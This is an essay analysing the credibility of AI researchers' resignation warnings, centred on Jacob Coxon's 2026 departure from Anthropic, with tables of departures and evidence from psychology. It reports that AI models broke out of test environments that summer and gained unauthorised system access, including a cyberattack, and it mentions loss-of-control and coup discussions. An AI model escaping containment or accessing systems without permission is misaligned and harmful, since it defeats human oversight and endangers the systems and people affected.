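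Campaigners for a stronger federal whistleblower law have emphasized personal sacrifice more than the senators did. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) opens with Kokotajlo's choice between nearly $2 million and his freedom to warn the public. The paper uses the money to show that the law failed him, an argument that doesn't depend on whether he is right about AI.

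If a law protecting whistleblowers worked, employees would sacrifice less to give warnings, so each warning would be a weaker sign of sincerity. But protected employees could also take evidence to regulators. Security records would be far more useful than any personal sacrifice for judging a claim like Saunders's that weak security would have let engineers steal OpenAI's models.

### Later witnesses

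Senators do dwell on a witness's losses when a company is still trying to impose them. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, testified about the company's dealings with China. An arbitrator had barred her from speaking out under a non-disparagement agreement, and she told senators it might be the last time she was allowed to speak, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said Meta was threatening her with $50,000 in damages for each public mention of Facebook. The threat helped him argue that the company had something to hide. Senators had less chance to make that argument with Saunders, because OpenAI had already backed down.

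Blumenthal and Hawley's old subcommittee heard from former insiders again in September 2025, when two former Meta researchers testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* hearing (2025). They alleged that Meta had buried research on child safety, a claim about conduct that internal documents could help settle.

After Coxon resigned in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. Only Hinton had left a leading AI company to warn the public, and *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (Common Dreams, 2026) introduced him that way.

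Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence by the time the briefing was due, as Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and he unveiled a bill for one a week later. The New York City Council speaker who invited Coxon to testify on 5 October had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

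Politicians who already hold a position can still give it higher priority after a warning. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days of Coxon's post. Some used the moment to promote bills they had already written, such as Ted Lieu's proposal to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Solender mentioned the equity Coxon had given up, but none of the lawmakers he quoted did.

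A senior committee Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually hurt their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a new select committee on AI, partly so that their own staff wouldn't have to learn the subject.

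## Repeated departures from OpenAI and other labs

The post that led dozens of members of Congress to call for action in September 2026 repeated a warning that departing researchers had been giving for more than three years. Repetition might make a warning more believable because more people vouch for it, or less believable because the disaster still hasn't happened. Which effect is more likely depends partly on what the earlier researchers said, and they did not all say the same thing.

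### The reasons they gave

| Left | Person | Main reason given, then or later | Kind of departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Google | To discuss AI's dangers without weighing the effect on Google | Warning about AI, no complaint about the employer |
| February 2024 | William Saunders, OpenAI | He had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions | Safety protest |
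| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | Safety protest |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | A project that mattered to him personally | Ordinary move, on his account |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders were neglecting safety | Safety protest |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, OpenAI | To do hands-on safety research at Anthropic | Ordinary move, on his account |
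| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI | More freedom to publish, and independence from the industry | Mostly an ordinary move, with a warning that no lab was ready |
| January 2025 (announced) | Steven Adler, OpenAI | The pace of AI development terrified him | Warning about the whole industry |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | To live closer to his values, write and study poetry | Career change, with a warning about AI, bioweapons and other crises |
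| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT | Protest about conduct, not catastrophe |

Only Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike plainly accused their own employer of mishandling catastrophic risk. All three left OpenAI within four months of one another.

Hinton's warning was about the technology. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, he had believed that general AI was decades away but was shortening that estimate, and he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly. That makes it hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled employee, but his departure is therefore no evidence of misconduct at Google.

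Leike made a claim about OpenAI's conduct, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, so its records could show whether he was right.

Sutskever is harder to classify. Lichtenberg counts him among the safety-motivated departures, but his public statement expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. The statement may have hidden a disagreement, since he had voted to remove Sam Altman six months earlier and OpenAI's exit contract still forbade criticism when he left. He did not call his exit a protest at the time, so that interpretation is an inference from the circumstances.

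Press lists of departures often blur these differences. In May 2024, Fortune grouped Sutskever and Leike with Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information. In February 2026, Barrett described the people who left that week as having built safety guardrails, although Hitzig had resigned over advertising.

### How much of OpenAI's safety staff left

Kokotajlo estimated from a count that nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left by August 2024. He told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on the subject and about 16 remained, which means about 47 per cent had left. The figure grew as other writers repeated it. By October, Fortune (2024) wrote "around half", and *End of an Era*, an article about Brundage's resignation, said that Fortune had reported "more than half".

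Kokotajlo was not a neutral source, and he had already left OpenAI when he gave the count. But he still had friends working on safety there, and OpenAI gave no figure of its own in its reply to Goldman. He acknowledged that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

OpenAI does not publish a normal turnover rate for comparable researchers. If a quarter of them left in an ordinary year, which would be high for most employers, a group of 30 would lose about five people in eight months. The chance of losing 14 or more in that time would be about 1 in 5,000 if each person decided independently. The actual loss corresponds to an annual rate of about 61 per cent.

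Ordinary turnover therefore doesn't explain the departures well, but the decisions to leave were not independent. Leike and Sutskever had led the main safety team, and OpenAI dissolved it after they left. Rivals were also hiring. Kokotajlo suspected that most of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to building human-level AI and unprepared for it, but he told Goldman that he could not speak for all of them. His list included Schulman, who had said publicly that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for safety research.

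OpenAI's growth shrank the safety group's share of the company more than the departures did. *End of an Era* put OpenAI's staff at 770 when Altman was fired in November 2023 and 1,700 a year later. Thirty people would be about 4 per cent of 770 and 1.8 per cent of 1,700, and 16 people would be just under 1 per cent of 1,700. These shares leave out any safety researchers OpenAI hired in the meantime, and Kokotajlo's count may have left them out too.

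### Several witnesses or one group?

In the earlier example, one sincerely alarmed insider, with a likelihood ratio of three, raised an observer's belief in the danger from 10 to 25 per cent. Three who reached their opinions independently should raise it to 75 per cent, because the ratios multiply (3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 1). But if two of them mostly picked up their alarm from the third, and those two therefore add a ratio of only 1.2 each, the observer's belief should rise only to 32 per cent. Both figures assume that the observer chose the three in advance.

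Real audiences also seem to care about independence. In 1981 psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty had students hear one or three arguments for a proposal, from one or three speakers. Three speakers who each gave a different argument persuaded the students most. A new speaker apparently made students think harder about the next argument, and extra speakers made weak arguments less persuasive. In the equation used earlier for surprising speakers, extra speakers raise k, the amount of scrutiny.

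Harkins and Petty reported in 1987 that the advantage of having several speakers largely disappeared when students believed the speakers had worked together as a committee. It returned when the experimenters described the committee's members as having different perspectives. Students seem to have assumed that people from one group would draw on the same knowledge, so hearing from another member was not worth much extra thought.

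Many of the people who left OpenAI seem to have belonged to one group, so their warnings may not be independent. Leike, Saunders and Aschenbrenner had all worked on the same safety team. Gizmodo noticed that none of the three appeared on an early copy of the November 2023 letter in which more than 700 staff supported Altman. Kokotajlo was missing too. They may have signed a later version, but their absence from the early copy is some evidence that they differed from most of their colleagues before they resigned.

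Brundage fits that pattern less well. According to *End of an Era*, he was among the first to sign the letter calling for Altman's return. His later warning that no lab was ready for human-level AI was therefore less predictable, and by Calvert's reasoning it should count for more, even though his resignation was milder. Hinton worked at a different company and had spent his career developing neural networks, so his alarm is also more independent than another OpenAI safety team member's would be.

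Kokotajlo told Goldman that the 2024 exits had not been "a coordinated thing" and that people were "individually giving up". Separate decisions to leave are more informative than an organised walkout, but the people who left could still have relied on the same arguments. He also warned that people inside AI companies follow the majority's opinion. The same pressure could affect a safety team of 30.

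In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies by Lichtenberg's count, or more than 1,300 by Nolan's, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter avoids part of the problem with counting resignations, because people can sign without quitting. But everyone signed the same text, so Harkins and Petty's results suggest that it would prompt less thought than a handful of people from different companies giving different reasons. Signers also gave up much less than people who resign, and someone could support slower development without expecting extinction.

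People can come to believe a statement more because they have met it before, even if they don't think about the arguments for it. Psychologists call this the truth effect. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement feels familiar. Roggeveen and Johar tested this explanation against another, that people attribute the repetitions to different sources and so believe that many people agree. If either process applies to AI warnings, a reader might find the tenth more plausible than the first without learning anything new from it.

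### Warnings without a disaster

The main reason to expect repeated departures to make warnings less believable comes from research on weather alerts. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings have been false alarms, and forecasters worry that people will stop taking shelter. The evidence that false alarms have this effect is mixed.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US areas with higher and lower false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 onwards. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people than otherwise expected. The comparison has the advantage of measuring deaths rather than what people say they would do, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways the analysis did not capture.

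Surveys conflict on whether false alarms make people less responsive to weather warnings. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, called earlier research "incomplete and inconclusive". In their own regional survey, people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. People who *thought* false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. Residents' impressions of the false-alarm rate were also unrelated to the actual rate, and a false alarm is unlikely to damage trust if people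 do not realise it was false.

An experiment at the University of Washington, described on the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb, gives some support to both sides. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads against ice, and varied how often a computer advised salting when no frost came. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no clear difference. People followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost.

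That last result favours warnings that state a probability. Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, so he thinks a decade without one is the most likely outcome. Such a decade would not make his warning a false alarm, as it would a flat claim that AI is about to kill everyone.

The comparison with tornadoes is limited because a tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and residents can then see whether the tornado came. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which was still more than three years away when he posted the warning. Most of the earlier warnings had no deadline. Listeners may still find the warnings repetitive, but they cannot yet count them as false alarms.

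Readers may instead think of insiders who were wrong. In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) writes that Coxon's post reminded her of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. She recalled that he had resigned, but Google dismissed him. Most researchers thought he was wrong. Comparing Coxon with Lemoine rather than Hinton gives readers a reason to doubt Coxon.

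In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press). Neither incident was close to a catastrophe, but both were the kind of event that departing researchers had said to expect. By September, a new warning no longer followed a series of warnings after which nothing had gone wrong.

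### Had the resignations become routine?

Reporters have treated dramatic resignations and public warnings about AI as familiar events. Nolan described such resignations as "not uncommon in the AI industry". Forlini (2026), also writing in Fortune, began her article on Coxon with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". The post had more than 150 million views by the time her article was published.

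Lichtenberg compiled the closest thing to a comparable series of view counts. Leike's May 2024 post drew 6.1 million views, Sharma's in February 2026 about 1 million in its first 48 hours, and Coxon's more than 100 million within days. Views fell from Leike to Sharma, although we would have expected a rise if each resignation made the next more credible. They then rose from Sharma to Coxon, so the public does not seem to have steadily lost interest either.

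View counts are a crude measure. Leike was well known and resigned during a scandal, and his total probably covers a much longer period than Sharma's. Hinton gave his warning in a newspaper interview, which has no equivalent count. One person can view a post several times without believing it.

Search data are an imperfect measure of a resignation's effect because they can jump for no obvious reason. Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and dropped back the next day, with no prominent resignation near either date. After Coxon's post, other events soon made its effect hard to isolate. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that attention to AI risk surged, then rose further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

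Fatigue also requires people to have heard the earlier warnings. Leike's and Sharma's posts had about 7 million views between them. Even if each view came from a different person who later saw Coxon's post once, those people would account for only 7 per cent of its first 100 million views. Many others heard of the earlier exits through the news, but Coxon's may well have been the first that a large part of the audience had heard of. Journalists who had covered each resignation could therefore find them routine while they were still new to most readers.

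Commentators mostly attributed the larger reaction to changed circumstances. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argued that the summer's incidents and AI's rapid progress had made people more receptive to warnings than before. Lichtenberg pointed to growing opposition to data centres, but noted that polls turned against them in February and March 2026, almost exactly when Sharma's resignation drew a far smaller audience, so that backlash alone cannot have been enough. He added that posts sometimes spread for arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts share them first, and that people then take a claim more seriously because they keep seeing it. True and false warnings can spread this way equally easily.

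The size of Coxon's audience is strong evidence that repeated resignations had not made the public stop paying attention. It is much weaker evidence about whether resigning still earned extra trust, which, by Petty and colleagues' reasoning, fades once audiences expect such sacrifices. Millions of people could read a resignation post and still trust its writer less than they would have trusted Leike. An experiment could test this by telling half its participants about the earlier departures before showing everyone the same new one.

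## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. He had spent about three years on pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI, where he contributed to GPT-4o.

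Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, while Jan Leike and William Saunders had worked on safety. By Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, Coxon's alarm should count for more than theirs, unless he already feared AI when he took the job.

### The post and its first two days

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. As Nolan reported, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed every rival would handle it less responsibly. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he also called on other employees to rethink their work.

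The passage that spread most widely was about what insiders believe. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Coxon as writing that people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words for the press admit in private that they are afraid. Colleagues could immediately confirm or deny this claim because it was about their own opinions.

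Several people confirmed Coxon's account within hours. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the resignation the next morning in Europe and already included Evan Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct. Mills reported that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by Wednesday evening. Politicians in both American parties soon reacted, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg noted that a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

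Coxon was more cautious when Mills interviewed him on Wednesday. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead. Axios called him a "whistleblower" in its headline, but whistleblowers usually reveal wrongdoing, and he had told Mills about a danger he expected.

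### What leaving cost him

Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, and equity there starts to vest after six. He therefore gave up all the equity Anthropic had promised him, but none he had already earned, and he kept his equity in OpenAI.

The Axios headline said Coxon "gave up his equity". Readers who saw only the headline could think he had surrendered shares he owned, or that he no longer had a stake in any AI company. Mills's article corrects both impressions. The headline of Kanchwala (2026), *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, is more accurate but also leaves out the OpenAI shares.

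The size of the grant is not public. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, who had about $700,000 of OpenAI equity after eight months there. At the same rate, Coxon would have earned about $525,000 for his first six months at Anthropic, which is a rough estimate of what he lost by leaving in September instead of November. The whole grant would have been about $4.2 million, earned over four years on the common schedule. His actual grant could have been much larger or smaller.

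Ho's case also shows that forfeiting shares doesn't necessarily mean someone fears a catastrophe. He left OpenAI because he thought AI companies were greatly overvalued, and someone who believes that can give up unvested shares fairly easily.

Coxon could probably have sold some of his Anthropic shares soon after they vested. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and when he resigned, reports suggested it could list as early as mid-October at a value approaching $2 trillion. It listed at $83 a share in November, the month his first shares would have vested. On 20 November the shares closed at $88.91, 7 per cent higher (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

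In the earlier worked example, a believer gave up less than a pretender because she expected a catastrophe to make her shares worthless before she could sell them. Coxon feared a catastrophe by the end of the decade, so shares he could sell within months were worth nearly as much to him as to a colleague who thought AI was safe. He therefore gave up more, in his own view, than the believer in the example. But a pretender in his position would have given up about as much, which leaves almost no difference in cost to make the signal informative.

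His timing is better evidence. Someone who wanted only fame and money could have waited two months, collected the first shares, and then resigned and published much the same post. A person who thought the work was dangerous would have had a reason not to wait. The main weakness in this argument is that a resignation just before a famous company's listing may attract more attention than one just after it.

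His OpenAI equity may well be worth more than the Anthropic shares he would have received in November. He worked at OpenAI for roughly two years and eight months, long enough for two-thirds of a four-year grant to vest, and the company was preparing to go public, reportedly at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. The experiments on tainted altruism suggest that some people may judge him harshly for keeping a stake in a rival, although he disclosed it himself the day after the post.

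That stake gives him a reason to attack Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why he was harder on OpenAI's staff than on Anthropic's, or why he wanted both companies to slow down.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

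Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI models, said he was speaking for himself, not the company. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years, and that senior employees tend to be the most concerned. He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, while researchers have only methods that "nudge" models towards better behaviour. Lichtenberg reported that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

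| What Coxon claimed | What current staff said | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| People who build AI believe it could kill everyone | Hubinger and Marks agreed | An anonymous survey of staff |
| Senior people are more afraid than they admit in public | Marks said that concern rises with seniority | The same survey, broken down by rank |
| Anthropic is in a race and is not acting responsibly | Marks described the pressure to race; Hubinger said the company was trying its best | Records of delayed or skipped safety work |
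| No other human activity is as dangerous | Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of extinction | No direct check in advance |

Hubinger gave odds for the next ten years, but the claim he was endorsing, Coxon's, was about the end of the decade, a little over three years away. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk before the end of the decade would be only 3 or 4 per cent. Hubinger's estimate for that shorter period could be higher, since he said "greater than" 10 per cent and may think the danger is concentrated in the early years. But readers who combined the two posts could easily conclude, wrongly, that he had given a one-in-ten chance of extinction by 2030.

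His statement went more clearly against his employer's interest than Coxon's did. He led Anthropic's work on alignment, and he said the company did not know how to align superintelligence when it was about to sell shares to the public. Investors might be impressed to hear that a product is dangerously powerful, but they have less reason to welcome hearing that its maker has no plan for controlling it. If he held shares, as Anthropic's employees generally did, he was also putting their value at risk.

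The rest of what he wrote deserves less credit. His remark that Anthropic was trying its best reflects well on his employer and on him, and under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Williamson*, the damaging admission does not make that remark more credible.

There are also reasons to discount the admission itself. Anthropic has long presented itself as the cautious AI company, so its staff may risk less by talking about danger than employees elsewhere. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a spokesperson told CNBC the company had always been open about AI's unprecedented risks. Hubinger and Marks also work on safety, which makes their alarm more predictable than Coxon's and gives them a professional reason to stress how much remains unsolved.

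Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked for the same company and probably knew many of the same facts and arguments, so they were not independent witnesses. Support from outside Anthropic helps a little. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term and said most people could die. But people who study AI risk read one another's work, and these supporters all spoke after Coxon's post had become famous.

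On balance, the staff's statements should carry more weight than Coxon's resignation as evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe. Coxon was probably sincere, given what he lost by resigning, but he could have misjudged his colleagues after only four months there. Hubinger and Marks knew their own opinions and had more time to learn what others thought. Neither the resignation nor the statements add much evidence about whether AI will kill anyone, because Hubinger gave only his estimate and the incidents Marks cited were already public.

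Some commentators also found the replies more striking than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that former employees had made such claims before and that the responses from current staff were "more shocking". Nolan and Lichtenberg likewise presented the replies as something that set this departure apart from earlier ones. These writers follow AI closely, so they may have been more tired of resignations than most readers were. The resignation still mattered, because Hubinger and Marks were answering Coxon and might otherwise have said nothing that week.

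### The sceptics

Doubts about Coxon appeared quickly. On 10 September, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated".

Coxon's youth and short tenure are fair reasons for caution. Lichtenberg pointed out that more senior and better-credentialed people had already given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. Four months is a short time to judge a company with thousands of employees, and people who quit that soon may simply dislike the job. But the objection about tenure is strongest against his description of Anthropic's culture, which senior colleagues supported. It is weaker against his description of OpenAI, where he had worked much longer, although no current OpenAI employee is known to have endorsed his remark that its staff had not absorbed the stakes.

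The planned listing gave sceptics another reason to question Coxon's motives, since a delay might have helped OpenAI, in which he still had shares. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote on X that Anthropic must pause its share offering until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims. It is hard to say what an investigator would have looked for, because Coxon had reported no particular breach at Anthropic and Hubinger had already confirmed what he said about staff opinion. The offering went ahead in November. Together with a private sale of shares, it raised about $107 billion, or nearly $120 billion including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy.

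Other critics suspected marketing, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour large, established companies. Axios replied that its reporters had been talking for months to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly frightened and had seen models the public had not. It acknowledged, however, that nobody outside the companies could validate such vague warnings.

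These conversations are useful evidence of sincerity, though weaker than remarks that staff never expected a journalist to hear. The marketing theory also fits a chief executive, who can profit from making AI sound powerful, better than it fits Coxon. He had no Anthropic shares, and campaigning to slow both companies down would be an unlikely way to raise the value of his OpenAI shares.

Anthropic's successful listing does not settle the argument. Its shares rose above the offer price ten weeks after one employee warned of extinction and another said there was no plan to prevent it. Investors may have found the warnings impressive, as the marketing theory predicts, but they may equally have ignored them. They could also have believed the warnings and still bought, because selling shares would not protect them from a catastrophe that kills everyone.

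Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, was the most senior official known to have rejected the warning. At a defence industry conference in Washington on 10 September, he said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He argued that the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the potential harms.

Michael's department was in a court dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models, and he told reporters that it had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. People could expect a department that objects to an AI company's safeguards to play down the danger, so under Eagly's model his dismissal should persuade them less than the same words from an official with no such dispute. He might still be right that the market, cooperation and contact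 with government can reduce the risk, but he described this remedy only in general terms, and Hubinger had said that the technical part of it did not yet exist.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus made a better objection, telling Business Insider that he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. He was disputing the warning's accuracy, which neither Coxon's lost shares nor Hubinger's candour can establish.

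Coxon gave a partial answer at Stanford University in November, when he named biological weapons, AI-designed nanotechnology and attacks on infrastructure as ways AI could threaten humanity's existence. He argued that attackers have the advantage in biological warfare, so someone with a weaker model could still harm someone with a stronger one. This is a good reason to fear mass casualties, but it doesn't explain how everyone would die, which is what Marcus was asking.

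### Why this warning spread

The equity Coxon gave up can explain only a small part of the attention the post received. The post had already passed 115 million views when Mills broke the news of the missed vesting date on Wednesday evening. It later reached 150 million, so at least three-quarters of the views came before that news.

AI models broke out of test environments that summer, in incidents that included a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents gave readers something more concrete than a forecast. Marks cited them, as did Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who responded to the resignation by promoting a bill on oversight of advanced models.

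The July 2026 staff letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI development followed one of the incidents. The Next Web reports roughly 1,400 signatories, somewhat more than other counts. The letter had far more insiders behind it than Coxon's post, some of them much more senior, but politicians reacted to it far less, so numbers and seniority were not enough to produce such a reaction. The letter may still have helped by giving reporters evidence that Coxon was not alone, and most of the longer articles about him mentioned it.

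According to Axios, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also said days earlier that AI was entering a frightening phase that would be hard to control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the same month that the moment called for extreme caution. These remarks made it harder to dismiss a similar warning from Coxon, who was 27. In theory, they should also have made his warning less surprising and so less informative, but that need not have limited how widely it spread.

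The wording probably helped as well. Leike complained in 2024 about safety culture and "shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma wrote in February 2026 that "the world is in peril". Coxon said who was afraid, what they feared and when it might happen, then immediately denied that it was a marketing stunt. Even Michael described the post as a collection of existing fears in "one well-written tweet".

A single case isn't enough to separate these explanations properly. The incidents are the best-supported explanation, because they happened after Sharma's resignation and because the letter, Coxon's colleagues and some politicians all referred to them. But the letter came soon after an incident and drew much less attention, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the executives' remarks, the wording, the replies from current staff or luck. Polls taken afterwards are better evidence than view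 counts of whether people believed the post.

### At Stanford two months later

On 9 November Coxon discussed his warning with the political scientist Rob Reich before about 200 people at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. By then he was accusing the companies of bad faith. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) quotes him as saying that they "only give lip service to slowing down" to keep employees from leaving in large numbers.

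This goes further than what he told Mills in September, and he had not worked at either company in the meantime. He may have drawn on things he saw earlier, but Grayson reports him arguing that companies want to move as fast as possible for financial reasons. Anyone can make that argument, so his former job adds little to it.

The public record is mixed. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed" where the two conflicted (Huamani 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had also done more than make statements, since both had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

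If Coxon is right about the companies' motives, employees have some power over the companies as long as they might leave. Employees who resign give up their share of that power, but their resignations can make the remaining staff's threat to leave more believable. His theory therefore does not clearly favour leaving or staying.

According to Grayson, he also said that people at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and people who wrote the AI 2027 forecast had privately discussed whether the world would benefit from an Anthropic-led coup against the US government. His sacrifice does nothing to support this serious allegation. Before drawing any conclusion from it, a listener would need to know who said what, and whether they were proposing a coup or only debating a hypothetical.

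Coxon's main proposal was to limit training to 5 per cent of the computing power used for AI, with an international agency monitoring chips to enforce the limit. He hoped this would give researchers more time to work on alignment. He thought organising at national level would achieve more than protests at individual companies, but he did not seem to enjoy campaigning. He called political activism "kind of cringe" and, when Reich asked whether he would prefer a benevolent technocrat to solve the problem, he agreed that ideally he would. He also said most people who oppose AI do so for the wrong reasons, such as climate change. These remarks were unlikely to win him allies, which makes it harder to believe that he was following a publicity plan.

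He was also disappointed with what he had achieved. "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind," he said, two months after one of the most widely viewed posts about AI. The remark is weak evidence that he did not resign mainly to become famous. Someone who had would have less reason to complain, but people who want attention often want more of it.

When Reich asked what career advice he would give students, Coxon said that those with technical skills had about a year to contribute at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the work of improving itself. After that, he said, "it's all politics for all of us". This is in tension with his earlier call for staff to rethink their work, though he may have been describing how little time was left rather than recommending the job. Outsiders should be able to check his forecast by November 2027, long before they could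 test his warning about extinction, by seeing whether newly hired researchers still contribute anything to these companies' models.

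## What departing researchers lose and gain by warning

Jacob Coxon lost his Anthropic shares but gained an audience at Stanford and an invitation from the New York City Council. A warning is a statement against interest only if it would leave the speaker worse off. If departing researchers usually gain more than they lose by warning people about AI, listeners have no reason to find the warnings more believable because of what the researchers gave up.

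### Five cases

The table runs to early December 2026. "Unknown" means that no figure appears to be public.

| Who left | Money lost | Money kept | Career effects | Gains in status or influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Unvested equity and later pay; amounts unknown | Vested equity he put at $1.7 million | Runs a small nonprofit; salary unknown | A widely read forecast, Senate testimony |
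| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Nearly $1 million in equity, by his own account | Unknown | Lost his job, then founded a hedge fund | A viral essay, rich backers, influence in Washington |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Unvested equity, if any; amount unknown | Vested equity, if any; amount unknown | Similar research at Anthropic within weeks | 6.1 million views for his criticism |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | All his Anthropic equity; amount unknown | OpenAI equity; amount unknown | Unknown | More than 150 million views, speaking invitations |
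| Three safety researchers, OpenAI | Their jobs; equity unknown | Unknown | Dismissed for allegedly mishandling information | Press attention; lasting effect unknown |

Aschenbrenner did not choose to lose his job, but he did choose to turn down equity. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had been just short of his vesting cliff, and that OpenAI offered him the equity anyway if he signed its exit agreement, which he refused to do. OpenAI's later promise not to cancel equity covered only vested shares, so he probably never received any. If so, he gave up money to stay free to speak, whereas Kokotajlo risked a larger sum and kept it.

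Aschenbrenner also believes that OpenAI fired him partly because of an internal warning. He had sent the board a memo arguing that weak security left the company's models open to theft by foreign spies, and the company reprimanded him. He said it later cited that reprimand as the reason for firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told staff that he had leaked information. He said the leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment.

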